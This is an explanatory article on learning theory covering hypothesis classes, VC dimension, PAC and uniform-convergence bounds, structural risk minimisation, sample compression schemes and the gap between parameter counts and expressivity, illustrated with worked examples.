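# Cardinality and expressivity of hypothesis classes in learning theory

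## Hypothesis classes and three measures of their size

Learning theory, a branch of computer science and statistics, studies when a method trained on a limited set of examples will do well on new cases. Its central object is the *hypothesis class*, the set of all functions that a learning method can return. Fitting a straight line to a scatter of points means choosing from the class of all straight lines. Training a neural network means choosing from the class of all functions the network can compute under some setting of its numerical weights.

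A bigger class is more likely to contain a good function, but it also contains more bad functions that happen to match the examples, and the learner may pick one of those. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved theorems about this tradeoff in 1971, but the theorems give little guidance about modern neural networks, whose classes are large enough to match even random labels and which still do well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) present this puzzle to philosophers in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. Much of the dispute is about what "size" should mean and whether the size of the class is the right thing to look at.

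### Inputs, labels and errors

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts with an example about papayas. Someone new to an island wants to use a papaya's colour and softness to predict whether it will be tasty. These two features form the *input*, $x$, and the *label*, $y$, is 1 if the papaya is tasty and 0 if not. A *hypothesis* $h$ is a function from inputs to labels, so it predicts a label for every possible papaya. The learner gets a training sample $S$ of $m$ papayas that somebody has already tasted and must return a hypothesis.

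There has to be some link between the papayas already eaten and the ones still to come. The usual assumption is that all of them are independent draws from one source, a fixed probability distribution $D$ that the learner does not know. This is a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, as Sterkenburg and colleagues remark, though it is not what the dispute over neural networks is about. Given the assumption, every hypothesis has two error rates:

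$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of training examples that } h \text{ gets wrong}}{m}, \qquad L_D(h) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[h(x) \neq y].$$

$L_S(h)$ is the *training error*, which the learner can compute. $L_D(h)$ is the *true error*, the chance of a mistake on a fresh draw. The learner aims to make the true error small but cannot observe it. The *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error.

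An obvious strategy, called *empirical risk minimisation*, is to return the function with the fewest training errors. If a hypothesis is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error approaches its true error as the sample grows. But the learner chooses a hypothesis after seeing the sample, so a low training error may not mean a low true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the extreme case of a rule that outputs the recorded label for any papaya identical to one in the sample, and 0 for every other papaya. Its training error is zero, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no exact combination of colour and softness occurs twice, its true error is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

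### Why some preference among functions is unavoidable

The same problem appears in a case small enough to count. Let an input be three binary digits $x_1x_2x_3$, so there are eight possible inputs. A function labels each of the eight 0 or 1, which makes $2^8 = 256$ functions (the Boolean functions of three variables). Suppose the sample gives 000 the label 0 and gives 110 and 111 the label 1. This fixes three of the eight labels and leaves five open, so $2^5 = 32$ functions fit the sample perfectly. At each of the five unseen inputs, 16 of these functions output 1 and 16 output 0, so a learner that treats all 256 functions alike has no reason to prefer either label. Even when the sample covers seven of the eight inputs, two functions still fit, and they disagree about the eighth.

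So to predict anything about unseen inputs, a learner must favour some functions over others on grounds other than fit to the training data. Theorists call this preference an *inductive bias*, and the "no free lunch" results make the need for one precise.

One form of inductive bias is to shrink the class. Take a *three-input unit*, which outputs 1 when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b > 0$$

and 0 otherwise, with each of $w_1, w_2, w_3$ and $b$ equal to −1, 0 or 1. It is a miniature perceptron, the single artificial neuron that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. A *parameter setting* is one choice of all four numbers, and there are $3^4 = 81$ of them. Between them they compute only 47 distinct functions.

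The shortfall arises because different settings can give the same outputs. Write a setting as $(w_1, w_2, w_3; b)$.

- Under (0, 0, 0; 1) the sum is always 1, and under (1, 1, 1; 1) it is always at least 1. Both settings therefore compute the function that outputs 1 on every input.
- Under (0, 0, 0; 0), (−1, −1, −1; 0) and (1, 0, 0; −1) the sum never rises above 0, so all three compute the function that always outputs 0.
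- (1, 1, 1; −1) outputs 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1. This is the majority function, and no other setting computes it.

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) write the general version as the *parameter–function map* $\theta \mapsto f_\theta$, which sends each parameter setting $\theta$ to the function it computes. For the three-input unit, it sends 81 settings to 47 functions, and the number of settings per function varies widely.

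Nine of the unit's 47 functions fit the earlier sample of three examples, compared with 32 of the full 256. Whether the smaller number helps depends on which function the learner selects. If majority is the true function and all eight inputs are equally likely, then majority, which is one of the nine, has a true error of 0. Six others, such as "copy $x_1$", have a true error of 25%, "at least one input is 1" has 37.5%, and the function with setting (1, 1, −1; 0) has 50%. All nine have a training error of zero, so empirical risk minimisation could select any of them, including the one that is wrong on half the inputs.

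A luckier sample leaves far fewer candidates. If 100 and 010 have label 0 while 110 and 101 have label 1, majority is the only one of the 47 functions that fits. The same four examples would leave 16 of all 256 functions.

The restricted class may not contain the true function. One example is *parity*, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. When $x_3$ is 0, parity becomes XOR, "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1". To compute XOR, the unit would need $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, and also $b \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$. The first pair adds up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$ and the second to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, a contradiction. The argument holds for any real weights, not just −1, 0 and 1, so no perceptron computes XOR. If parity is the true function, the best of the 47 functions gets two of the eight inputs wrong, and no amount of data will bring the true error below 25%.

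### Restricting a class and preferring some of its members

Leaving functions out of the class is a *restriction*. The learner can also keep a large class and use a *preference*, a ranking that determines which function it returns among those that fit equally well.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the difference with polynomials. To fit a curve to data, one can restrict the class to polynomials of degree 2, or allow degree 15 and add a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of $x$ it multiplies. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalised fit is also a straight line, because higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. The fit can still use those terms when the data have a more complicated shape. Wilson compared both methods, along with an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, on three problems of varying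 complexity and with training sets of different sizes. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two throughout. Wilson concludes that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since a preference can achieve the same effect without ruling out a function that might turn out to be right.

The penalty in that comparison suited the problems, but a preference can also favor the wrong functions. Among the nine functions, a preference for the fewest non-zero parameters selects "copy $x_1$" and "copy $x_2$", which have one each. If the true function is majority, both are wrong a quarter of the time. An advantage of a preference is that further data can overrule it, whereas a restriction is in effect a preference too strong for any data to overrule.

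### Three ways to count

The size of the three-input unit's class can mean any of three numbers. Its *cardinality*, the number of functions in it, is 47. The number of parameter settings that describe it is 81. Its *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of inputs that the class's functions can label in every possible way, is 4. According to MIT's lecture notes *Learnability and VC Dimension*, this is the maximum for linear classifiers of three inputs.

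A small change to the unit pulls the three numbers apart. Let the four parameters be any real numbers:

| Class | Parameter settings | Functions | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input unit, parameters −1, 0 or 1 | 81 | 47 | 4 |
| Same unit, any real parameters | infinitely many | 104 | 4 |
| Table with one free label for each of the eight inputs | 256 | 256 | 8 |

From the first row to the second, the number of settings becomes infinite, but the number of functions only roughly doubles and the VC dimension stays the same. Counting settings would therefore greatly overstate how much the class grows. The last row is the class of all Boolean functions of three inputs. It has far fewer settings than the real-valued unit, yet it contains every function that unit can compute and 152 more.

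With continuous inputs such as colour and softness, most classes of interest contain infinitely many functions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that this depends partly on how numbers are stored, since the class of all rectangles in the colour–softness plane is infinite but becomes finite if a computer stores each coordinate in 64 bits. Such choices change both the number of functions and the number of settings, so it matters which count an argument relies on.

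### Representing a function and learning it

A class *represents* a function if it contains the function or has members arbitrarily close to it. *Expressivity* concerns which functions a class can represent, and it doesn't depend on data. A procedure *learns* a function if, given a finite sample, it returns that function or one close to it. The unit represents majority, but a learner given only 000, 110 and 111 may well return a different function.

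The online Notebooks entry *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024) lists several steps between the two ideas. The first is that the function exists in the class, exactly or as a limit. The next is that it has the lowest expected loss, and the one after is that minimisers of training error approach it as the sample grows. The last three steps involve computation: some algorithm finds the function, then some tractable algorithm does, and finally *gradient descent*, the algorithm that nearly everyone uses, does. Gradient descent starts from random parameter values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. The well-known theorem that a wide enough neural network can approximate any reasonable function belongs near the start of this list, and does not show that an algorithm can find the function.

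*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) considers the parity of a chosen subset of $k$ inputs. A network with one hidden layer of $k+1$ simple units and modest weights computes this parity exactly. Parity is also easy to learn with the right method. Random examples give a system of linear equations modulo 2, and solving it by Gaussian elimination recovers the subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs.

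Shoshani and Shamir prove that gradient descent on that same kind of network, from a standard random start and with a little noise added at each step, needs a number of steps exponential in $k$ to make any meaningful progress. The gradient is exponentially small for nearly all weight values, so the parameters mostly drift at random. The proof covers one loss function and one simple type of network. They also note that other researchers have built contrived networks, with specially chosen starting values, on which gradient descent does learn parity. Whether a function is learnable therefore depends on the training procedure and its starting point.

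The *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, shows the same gap. It can represent parity if it includes a standard rescaling step called layer normalisation, but training consistently fails to learn it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to how little of the parameter space computes such functions, so the explanation involves the parameter–function map as well as the training method.

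### Four views of what governs generalisation

Researchers disagree about which of these quantities explains good performance on new data. The *capacity view*, which Sterkenburg and colleagues draw from the classical theory, is that a learner is guaranteed a small generalisation gap only if its class is limited in how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. The *code-length view*, which Wilson defends, is that the class can be any size, because a function with low training error and a short description in a code fixed beforehand will also have low true error. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tests the *parameter-share view*, or volume hypothesis, which holds that settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so even drawing settings at random until one fits should work. The *training-procedure view*, which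 *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes as the conventional wisdom, is that good performance comes from gradient descent, which tends to reach functions that generalise well even when many others fit the training data equally well.

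## The view that class capacity decides what can be learned

The capacity view starts from the problem that, in empirical risk minimisation, a low training error may be luck. Vapnik, Chervonenkis and their successors worked out how large a sample must be to make it unlikely that any function in the class is this lucky. With a sample that large, it hardly matters which well-fitting function the learner returns, and the only assumption about the data is that the examples are drawn independently from the same source. The required sample size depends on the *capacity* of the class, meaning how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels.

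### The guarantee for a finite class

Suppose a class $H$ has a finite number of functions, $|H|$, and one of them has a true error of 0. The learner returns any function that makes no training errors. Call a function *bad* if its true error is above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. The learner can return a bad function only if some bad function fits the whole sample.

A bad function labels a random example correctly with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$. The examples are independent, so the chance that it gets all $m$ of them right is less than

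$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 100 examples, the left-hand side is about 0.6%.

That is small for one function, but the class may contain a great many bad functions, and it takes only one to mislead the learner. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the *union bound*). Since there are at most $|H|$ bad functions, the chance that any of them fits the sample is less than $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below some small $\delta$, solve for $m$:

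$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With this many examples, the learner's function has true error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Such a learner is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$.

The number of functions enters only through its logarithm. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, doubling the class costs just 14 more examples, which is why the guarantee can be useful even for enormous classes. Consider conjunctions over 100 yes-or-no variables, such as "$x_3$ is 1 and $x_{17}$ is 0". Each variable must be 1, must be 0 or doesn't matter, so there are $3^{100}$ conjunctions, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the formula gives

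$$\frac{109.9 + 4.6}{0.05} \approx 2{,}290 \text{ examples},$$

although there are about $10^{30}$ possible inputs. The class of *all* Boolean functions of the same 100 variables has $2^{2^{100}}$ members. For that class the formula gives about 14 times as many examples as there are inputs, which is no help at all.

A neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ parameter settings and so computes at most that many functions. The natural logarithm of this number is about 11.1 million, and the formula gives about 222 million examples, or 222 per parameter.

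These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. For the three-input unit with its 47 functions, the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give 170 examples. But if the eight inputs are equally likely, 51 draws will include all eight with 99% probability, and the learner will then have seen the label of every input. The excess has two causes. The guarantee covers every data source, including ones where some inputs are rare. The union bound also adds up the chance that each bad function fits the sample as if no two could fit the same sample, although similar functions tend to fit or fail together.

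### When no function is perfect

Even the best function in the class makes mistakes if two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, or if the true function lies outside the class, as parity does for the three-input unit. A single training error then no longer rules a function out, so the learner has to compare error rates.

For one function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample:

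$$P\big(|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}.$$

Applying the union bound to all $|H|$ functions gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With this many examples, the training error of every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. This property is called *uniform convergence*. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes it as "what you see is what you get", because the training error is a fair guide to the true error whichever function the learner picks. Uniform convergence also justifies picking the function with the fewest training errors. Its training error is no higher than that of the function with the lowest true error, and each function's training error is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error, so the chosen function's true error is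 at most $2\varepsilon$ above the lowest in the class.

The main change is that $\varepsilon$ has become $\varepsilon^2$. Random fluctuations in an average shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so halving the tolerance takes four times as much data. The number of examples required rises from 2,290 to about 23,000 for the conjunctions, and from 222 million to about 2.2 billion for the million-parameter network.

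### Vacuous bounds

The noise-free formula can also run the other way. For a sample of a given size, it limits the true error of any function that fits the sample:

$$L_D(h) \le \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

When the million-parameter network fits 50,000 training examples without error, the right-hand side of the bound is about 222. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound permits every possible error rate and is called *vacuous*. For this network, it remains vacuous until the sample exceeds about 11 million examples.

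A vacuous bound is still true. It is only an upper limit, so it is consistent with a network whose true error is 2%, but this argument cannot explain why the error is that low. The bound may be vacuous partly because $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ counts parameter settings rather than distinct functions. A count of distinct functions would be smaller, but its logarithm would have to fall from 11 million to a few thousand to give a useful bound from 50,000 examples.

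### Counting labellings instead of functions

The finite-class formula fails for infinite classes. Suppose a classifier predicts that a papaya is tasty when its softness is above some threshold $t$. There are infinitely many thresholds, so $\ln|H|$ is infinite, but the class is not very flexible. Given three papayas with softness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, it can produce only four labellings: none tasty, only the softest, the two softest, or all three. No threshold labels the firmest papaya tasty and the softest one not tasty.

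The relevant count is therefore the number of ways the class can label a given set of points. The *growth function* $\Pi_H(m)$ is the largest number of different labellings that $H$ can give to $m$ points. For thresholds it is $m+1$, out of $2^m$ possible labellings. A class *shatters* a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, so their VC dimension is 1.

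The three-input unit shatters the four inputs 000, 100, 010 and 001, meaning that it can fit any labels for them. The unit's sum is $b$ at 000, and $w_1+b$, $w_2+b$ and $w_3+b$ at the other three.

- If the label of 000 should be 0, set $b=0$. Then set a weight to 1 if its input should get label 1, and to 0 otherwise.
- If the label of 000 should be 1, set $b=1$. Then set a weight to 0 if its input should get label 1, and to −1 otherwise.

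This covers all 16 labellings, so the VC dimension is at least 4. It is also at most 4. The unit separates its inputs with a plane in three-dimensional space, and Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recall the classical result that such half-spaces in $n$ dimensions have VC dimension $n+1$. The upper bound holds because any five points in three dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no plane can separate such groups.

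The definition requires only that *some* set of four inputs be shattered. The unit does not shatter 000, 100, 010 and 110, because one labelling of them is XOR, which the unit cannot compute.

To shatter $d$ points, a class needs at least $2^d$ functions, so the VC dimension is never more than $\log_2|H|$. For the 47 functions of the three-input unit, this gives an upper bound of 5, close to the true value of 4. The VC dimension can also be much smaller than $\log_2|H|$, as it is for the thresholds, which is the advantage of counting labellings rather than functions.

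### Why a finite VC dimension tames an infinite class

Below its VC dimension, a class can label some set of points in every possible way. Above it, the number of labellings falls far behind. The *Sauer–Shelah lemma* states that a class with VC dimension $d$ satisfies

$$\Pi_H(m) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} \le (m+1)^d.$$

Take linear classifiers of three continuous measurements, such as colour, softness and weight, for which $d=4$. On 100 papayas they can produce at most

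$$1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 + 3{,}921{,}225 = 4{,}087{,}976$$

labellings, out of $2^{100}$, which is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. On just the eight inputs of the three-input unit, the lemma gives a limit of 163 functions. The true number for real-valued parameters is 104.

The proof uses the fact that any finite collection of labellings shatters at least as many sets of points, counting the empty set, as it has members. A class with VC dimension $d$ shatters no set larger than $d$, so it cannot have more labellings than there are sets of at most $d$ points, which are the sets the sum counts.

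The growth function describes what a class does on a finite set of points, whereas the true error depends on all possible inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis connected the two with a *ghost sample*, a second sample of $m$ examples that exists only in the proof. If a function with true error above $\varepsilon$ fits the real sample perfectly and $m \ge 8/\varepsilon$, it will make at least $\varepsilon m/2$ errors on the ghost sample with probability at least 1/2.

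Now pool the two samples and shuffle which examples count as real and which as ghost. For a given labelling with $k$ errors in the pool, the chance that all of them land in the ghost half is at most $2^{-k}$. The class produces at most $\Pi_H(2m)$ labellings of the pool, so the union bound needs to cover only those. The chance that some bad function fits the real sample is therefore at most

$$2\,\Pi_H(2m)\,2^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

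This bound has the same form as the finite-class bound, with the growth function in place of $|H|$. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, $\Pi_H(2m)$ grows no faster than a power of $m$, while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so the product tends to zero. The class of linear classifiers of three measurements is infinite, but just over 2,000 examples are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

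### The fundamental theorem

A class is *learnable* in the PAC sense if one method works for every data source. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there must be a number of examples after which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the method returns a function whose true error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. This number may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the class, but not on the source.

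The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* states that, for two labels, a class is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Both conditions are also equivalent to the class having uniform convergence, and to empirical risk minimisation being enough to learn it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the uniform convergence part in 1971. In the 1980s Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth connected this result to PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant had defined in 1984.

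The ghost-sample argument explains why a finite VC dimension is sufficient for learning. A finite VC dimension is also necessary. Suppose the VC dimension is infinite. Then for any sample size $m$, the class shatters some set of $2m$ points. Let the data source draw uniformly from these points, and let the true labelling be any of the $2^{2m}$ possible ones. The class contains a function that fits each labelling perfectly.

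A sample of $m$ examples leaves at least half of the points unseen. Across the possible labellings, each unseen point has label 0 as often as label 1, just like the five unseen inputs among the 256 Boolean functions. Averaged over the labellings, any learner is therefore wrong half the time on the unseen points, so its expected error is at least 1/4. For at least one labelling, its expected error must be that high. Since no error rate is above 1, an average of 1/4 means that the learner has a true error of 1/8 or more at least one time in seven. More data does not help, because the same argument works with a larger shattered set.

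The rule that memorised papayas is an example. If the class contains, for every finite collection of papayas, a function that labels only those papayas tasty, the class shatters every finite set of papayas. Polynomials of a fixed degree have a finite VC dimension, but the class of all polynomials does not, because a polynomial of high enough degree can match any labels on any finite set of points.

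The theorem also has a quantitative version. When labels may be noisy, the number of examples needed lies between two constant multiples of

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. The original proof had an additional factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in front of $d$, and Alon and colleagues credit its removal to later work by Dudley, Haussler and Talagrand. When some function in the class is perfect, the number is of order $d/\varepsilon$ at a fixed confidence. In both cases the upper and lower limits match, so for guarantees of this kind no cleverer method could do much better.

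The lower limits, however, mean only that *some* data source requires this many examples. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the guarantees may be too pessimistic for real problems, where one can often rule out strange distributions, and cites experiments from as early as 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough. Some theorists have responded by proving faster rates under extra assumptions about the source. In 2021, Bousquet and colleagues changed the definition to let the sample size depend on the source.

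Large neural networks have finite VC dimensions, so they are learnable under the theorem, but these dimensions are generally far too large for the bound to be useful, and the networks can even fit random labels. A defender of the capacity view can correctly reply that nobody has a guarantee for such a network that holds for every source, as the lower bound proves. Whether performance on the sources people care about requires such a guarantee is a separate question.

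The theory extends to functions with numerical outputs, such as a prediction of how sweet a papaya will be, with the *fat-shattering dimension* replacing the VC dimension. A class fat-shatters $n$ points at scale $\gamma$ if each point can be given a threshold such that, for every way of marking the points high or low, some function in the class is at least $\gamma/2$ above the threshold at each high point and at least $\gamma/2$ below it at each low one. Variations smaller than $\gamma$ therefore do not count as capacity.

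In October 2026 Alon and colleagues proved the sharp rate. If $d$ is the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$, then on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to estimate every function's average to within $\gamma + \varepsilon$. This matches the rate for two labels. Earlier results had either the right rate with a larger error, $c\gamma + \varepsilon$ for some constant $c$, or the right error with extra logarithmic factors in the sample size.

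### Structural risk minimisation

The fundamental theorem seems to force a choice between a small class, which may contain no good function, and a large one, which needs more data than anyone has. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed *structural risk minimisation* in 1974 to avoid this choice. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel to the earlier paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2026) explains how the method works and what it can justify.

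Start with a sequence of classes $H_1, H_2, \ldots$, each with a finite VC dimension. An example is polynomials of degree at most 1, at most 2 and so on. Before seeing the data, give each class a weight $w(n)$, such that the weights add up to at most 1. The weight is the class's share of the allowed failure probability. Class $H_n$ may mislead the learner with probability at most $w(n)\delta$, so the chance that *any* class does so is still at most $\delta$. The learner then returns the function with the smallest value of

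$$L_S(h) + c\sqrt{\frac{d_n + \ln(1/w(n)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $d_n$ is the VC dimension of the class $H_n$ that contains $h$ (if there are several, the one with the smallest penalty counts), and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose, for example, that a polynomial of one variable labels an input 1 wherever the polynomial is positive. For degree $n$, the VC dimension is $n+1$. Suppose also that the weights are $2^{-n}$, $\delta = 0.01$ and, for simplicity, $c=1$. With 1,000 examples, the penalty is about 0.085 for degree 1 and 0.144 for degree 9, so the learner will prefer a polynomial of degree 9 to one of degree 1 only if it reduces the training error by about 6 percentage points. With 100,000 examples, a reduction of 0.6 points is enough. The penalty is therefore the kind of preference Wilson recommends, one that data can override, but the theory determines its size.

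The union of all the classes can have an infinite VC dimension, as the polynomials do. That does not contradict the fundamental theorem, because the guarantee is weaker. With high probability, the learner's true error is at most

$$\text{(best true error in the union)} + 2\times\text{(penalty of the class that contains the best function)}.$$

Nobody knows in advance which class that is, so nobody can say how many examples will be enough. If the best polynomial has degree 2, the guarantee becomes useful with far fewer examples than if it has degree 200. After training, the learner can compute the penalty of the class it chose, which bounds the gap between training error and true error. Sterkenburg also proves that plain empirical risk minimisation cannot achieve even this weaker kind of learning on a class with infinite VC dimension.

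Structural risk minimisation must still leave out some functions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The class of all functions on those inputs cannot be split into a sequence of classes that each have a finite VC dimension.

### The guarantee belongs to the class

The derivations do not prove Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be right. They depend only on how many functions the class contains or how many labellings those functions produce, not on what the functions are like.

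Suppose someone draws 47 of the 256 Boolean functions of three variables at random, before seeing any data. If one of them has zero error, the finite-class bound is the same as for the 47 functions of the three-input unit, though many of the drawn functions would be awkward to describe. The unit is a better choice only if there is reason to expect that it contains a good function. A random draw of 47 has only an 18% chance of including any given function.

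Sterkenburg recounts that Judea Pearl, having shown that hypotheses expressible in short sentences get better guarantees, observed in 1978 that their simplicity was incidental, because any set of equally many hypotheses would have done as well. There are few short descriptions, so a class of simple functions has to be small, but a small class can consist of complicated functions. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann turned this into an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which searches small classes of complex hypotheses and has a guarantee parallel to the one for simple hypotheses.

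Another difficulty is that the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. The VC dimension of a class depends only on the labels its functions produce, so describing them in a different language does not change it.

The bound also holds only if the class is fixed before the sample is drawn. After seeing the data, anyone can write down a degree-50 polynomial that fits it perfectly and declare a class containing only that polynomial. This class has VC dimension 0, but the guarantee does not apply to it. The probability in the guarantee is over random draws of the sample, so it is not the probability that the particular function learned is good.

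Sterkenburg defends a means-ends argument that anyone who wants these guarantees has to limit the capacity of the class or, for a richer union of classes, trade some fit for lower capacity. One objection, which draws on the philosopher John Norton, is that this preference for low capacity works only when the world happens to be simple in the matching sense. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues (2022) provide some support for the objection. They derived better bounds for structural risk minimisation when the data came from the simpler of two classes, and better bounds for empirical risk minimisation when the data came from the more complex one. Sterkenburg replies that the preference is a strategy, not a belief about the world. Starting with low-capacity classes and moving up as data accumulate eventually leads to the best function, even if that function is in a high-capacity class.

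The reply seems right, but it does not settle which sequence of classes to use. Ordering polynomials by degree gives a valid guarantee, and so does any other division into classes of finite VC dimension, including one that puts a strange set of high-degree polynomials first. The theory explains why a learner needs some such ordering, but choosing one that leads to a good function quickly requires knowledge of the problem.

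### Learning as compression

A different line of work connects capacity to how much of the training data a learner needs to keep. Suppose tasty papayas are exactly those inside some rectangle in the colour–softness plane. A learner can return the smallest rectangle that contains all the tasty papayas in the sample. At most four papayas fix this rectangle, one for each side. Someone given only those papayas could redraw the rectangle and recover the correct label of every papaya in the sample.

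This is a *sample compression scheme*, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. A compressor takes the labelled sample and passes on at most $k$ of its examples, perhaps with $b$ extra bits. A reconstructor receives only these and must return a function that labels the whole original sample correctly. The limits $k$ and $b$ must not depend on the sample size.

Compression guarantees learning by the same union-bound argument as before. Suppose the four positions in the sample that the compressor passes on are fixed in advance. The resulting rectangle depends only on those four papayas, so the other $m-4$ are a fair test of it. A rectangle with error above $\varepsilon$ classifies them all correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-4}$. The compressor can choose the positions after seeing the data, but there are only about $m^4/24$ choices, so the union bound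 multiplies this probability by that number. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 540 examples are enough. The ghost-sample bound, applied to the rectangles' VC dimension of 4, gave just over 2,000.

A few examples can convey much more than a message of bounded length. A message of at most $b$ bits can pick out only finitely many functions, but four examples can pick out any of infinitely many rectangles.

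Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether, conversely, every class with a finite VC dimension $d$ has a compression scheme whose size depends only on $d$. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size proportional to $d$ is enough. For decades, the known general schemes needed more examples as the sample grew. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found the first one that did not, but its size was exponential in $d$.

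In *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (November 2026) proved that every class of VC dimension $d$ has a sample compression scheme with $O(d^2\log^2 d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2 d)$ extra bits, where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of". A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 found the proof without hints about the method, at a cost of about $344. The size of its first scheme grew as roughly the 16th power of $d$, and the system then reduced the size in several steps. The human researchers later simplified the proof.

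The reconstructed function is a weighted majority vote among members of the class. Most of the examples that the compressor passes on specify which functions vote, which doesn't require their labels. These examples divide the class into groups, with two functions in the same group if they agree on all of the examples. The compressor and reconstructor share an ordering of the whole class, fixed in advance, and the first function in each group gets a vote. A much smaller set of $O(d\log d)$ labelled examples determines the weights.

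The hard part is choosing the first set so that a good vote exists. The proof adds examples in rounds, and each round that does not produce such a set raises the entropy of a probability distribution over the groups by at least a fixed amount. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of groups, and therefore the entropy, so the process must stop within $O(d\log d)$ rounds.

The theorem describes how the size of the scheme grows and has no immediate practical use. One constant in the proof is $2^{29}$, and Cai and colleagues make no claim about how long it takes to find the examples or reconstruct the function. Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture is still open. Some classes need at least $d$ examples, but nobody has found a class with two labels that needs more than $d$ labelled examples.

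With two labels, a class is learnable exactly when it is compressible, and every learnable class is now known to have a compression scheme of size at most polynomial in its VC dimension. This equivalence fails when the number of labels is unlimited. Cai and colleagues cite a result by Pabbaraju, who constructed a learnable class that has no compression scheme of bounded size. With unlimited labels, uniform convergence is also not necessary for learning, and a different measure of capacity, the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, determines which classes are learnable.

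## What a parameter count says about representable functions

The number of parameters is an unreliable measure of how many functions a class can represent, though it is often used as one. The real-valued three-input unit has infinitely many parameter settings but represents only 104 functions. Conversely, a class with a single parameter can have an infinite VC dimension.

### One parameter that fits any labels

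The functions that label a number $x$ as 1 when $\sin(ax) > 0$ and as 0 otherwise have only one parameter, $a$. At the points 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the binary digits of $a/\pi$ determine the labels one by one.

Let $a/\pi = 0.b_1b_2b_3\ldots$ in binary. Multiplying by $2^k$ moves the binary point $k$ places to the right, so at $x = 2^k$ the whole part of $ax/\pi$ ends in the binary digit $b_k$. If the fractional part is not zero, $\sin(ax)$ is positive when the whole part is even and negative when it is odd. The label of $2^k$ is therefore 1 when $b_k = 0$ and 0 when $b_k = 1$.

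Suppose the points 2, 4, 8 and 16 should get the labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. The first four binary digits of $a/\pi$ after the point must then be 0, 1, 1, 0, and a final 1 keeps the sine at the last point from being zero. In binary, 0.01101 is 13/32, so $a = 13\pi/32$. The values of $ax$ are $0.8125\pi$, $1.625\pi$, $3.25\pi$ and $6.5\pi$, and their sines are positive, negative, negative and positive, which gives the required labels. The same construction works for any labels on any number of points $2, 4, 8, \ldots$, though a thousand labels would need about a thousand digits. The class therefore shatters arbitrarily large sets of points.

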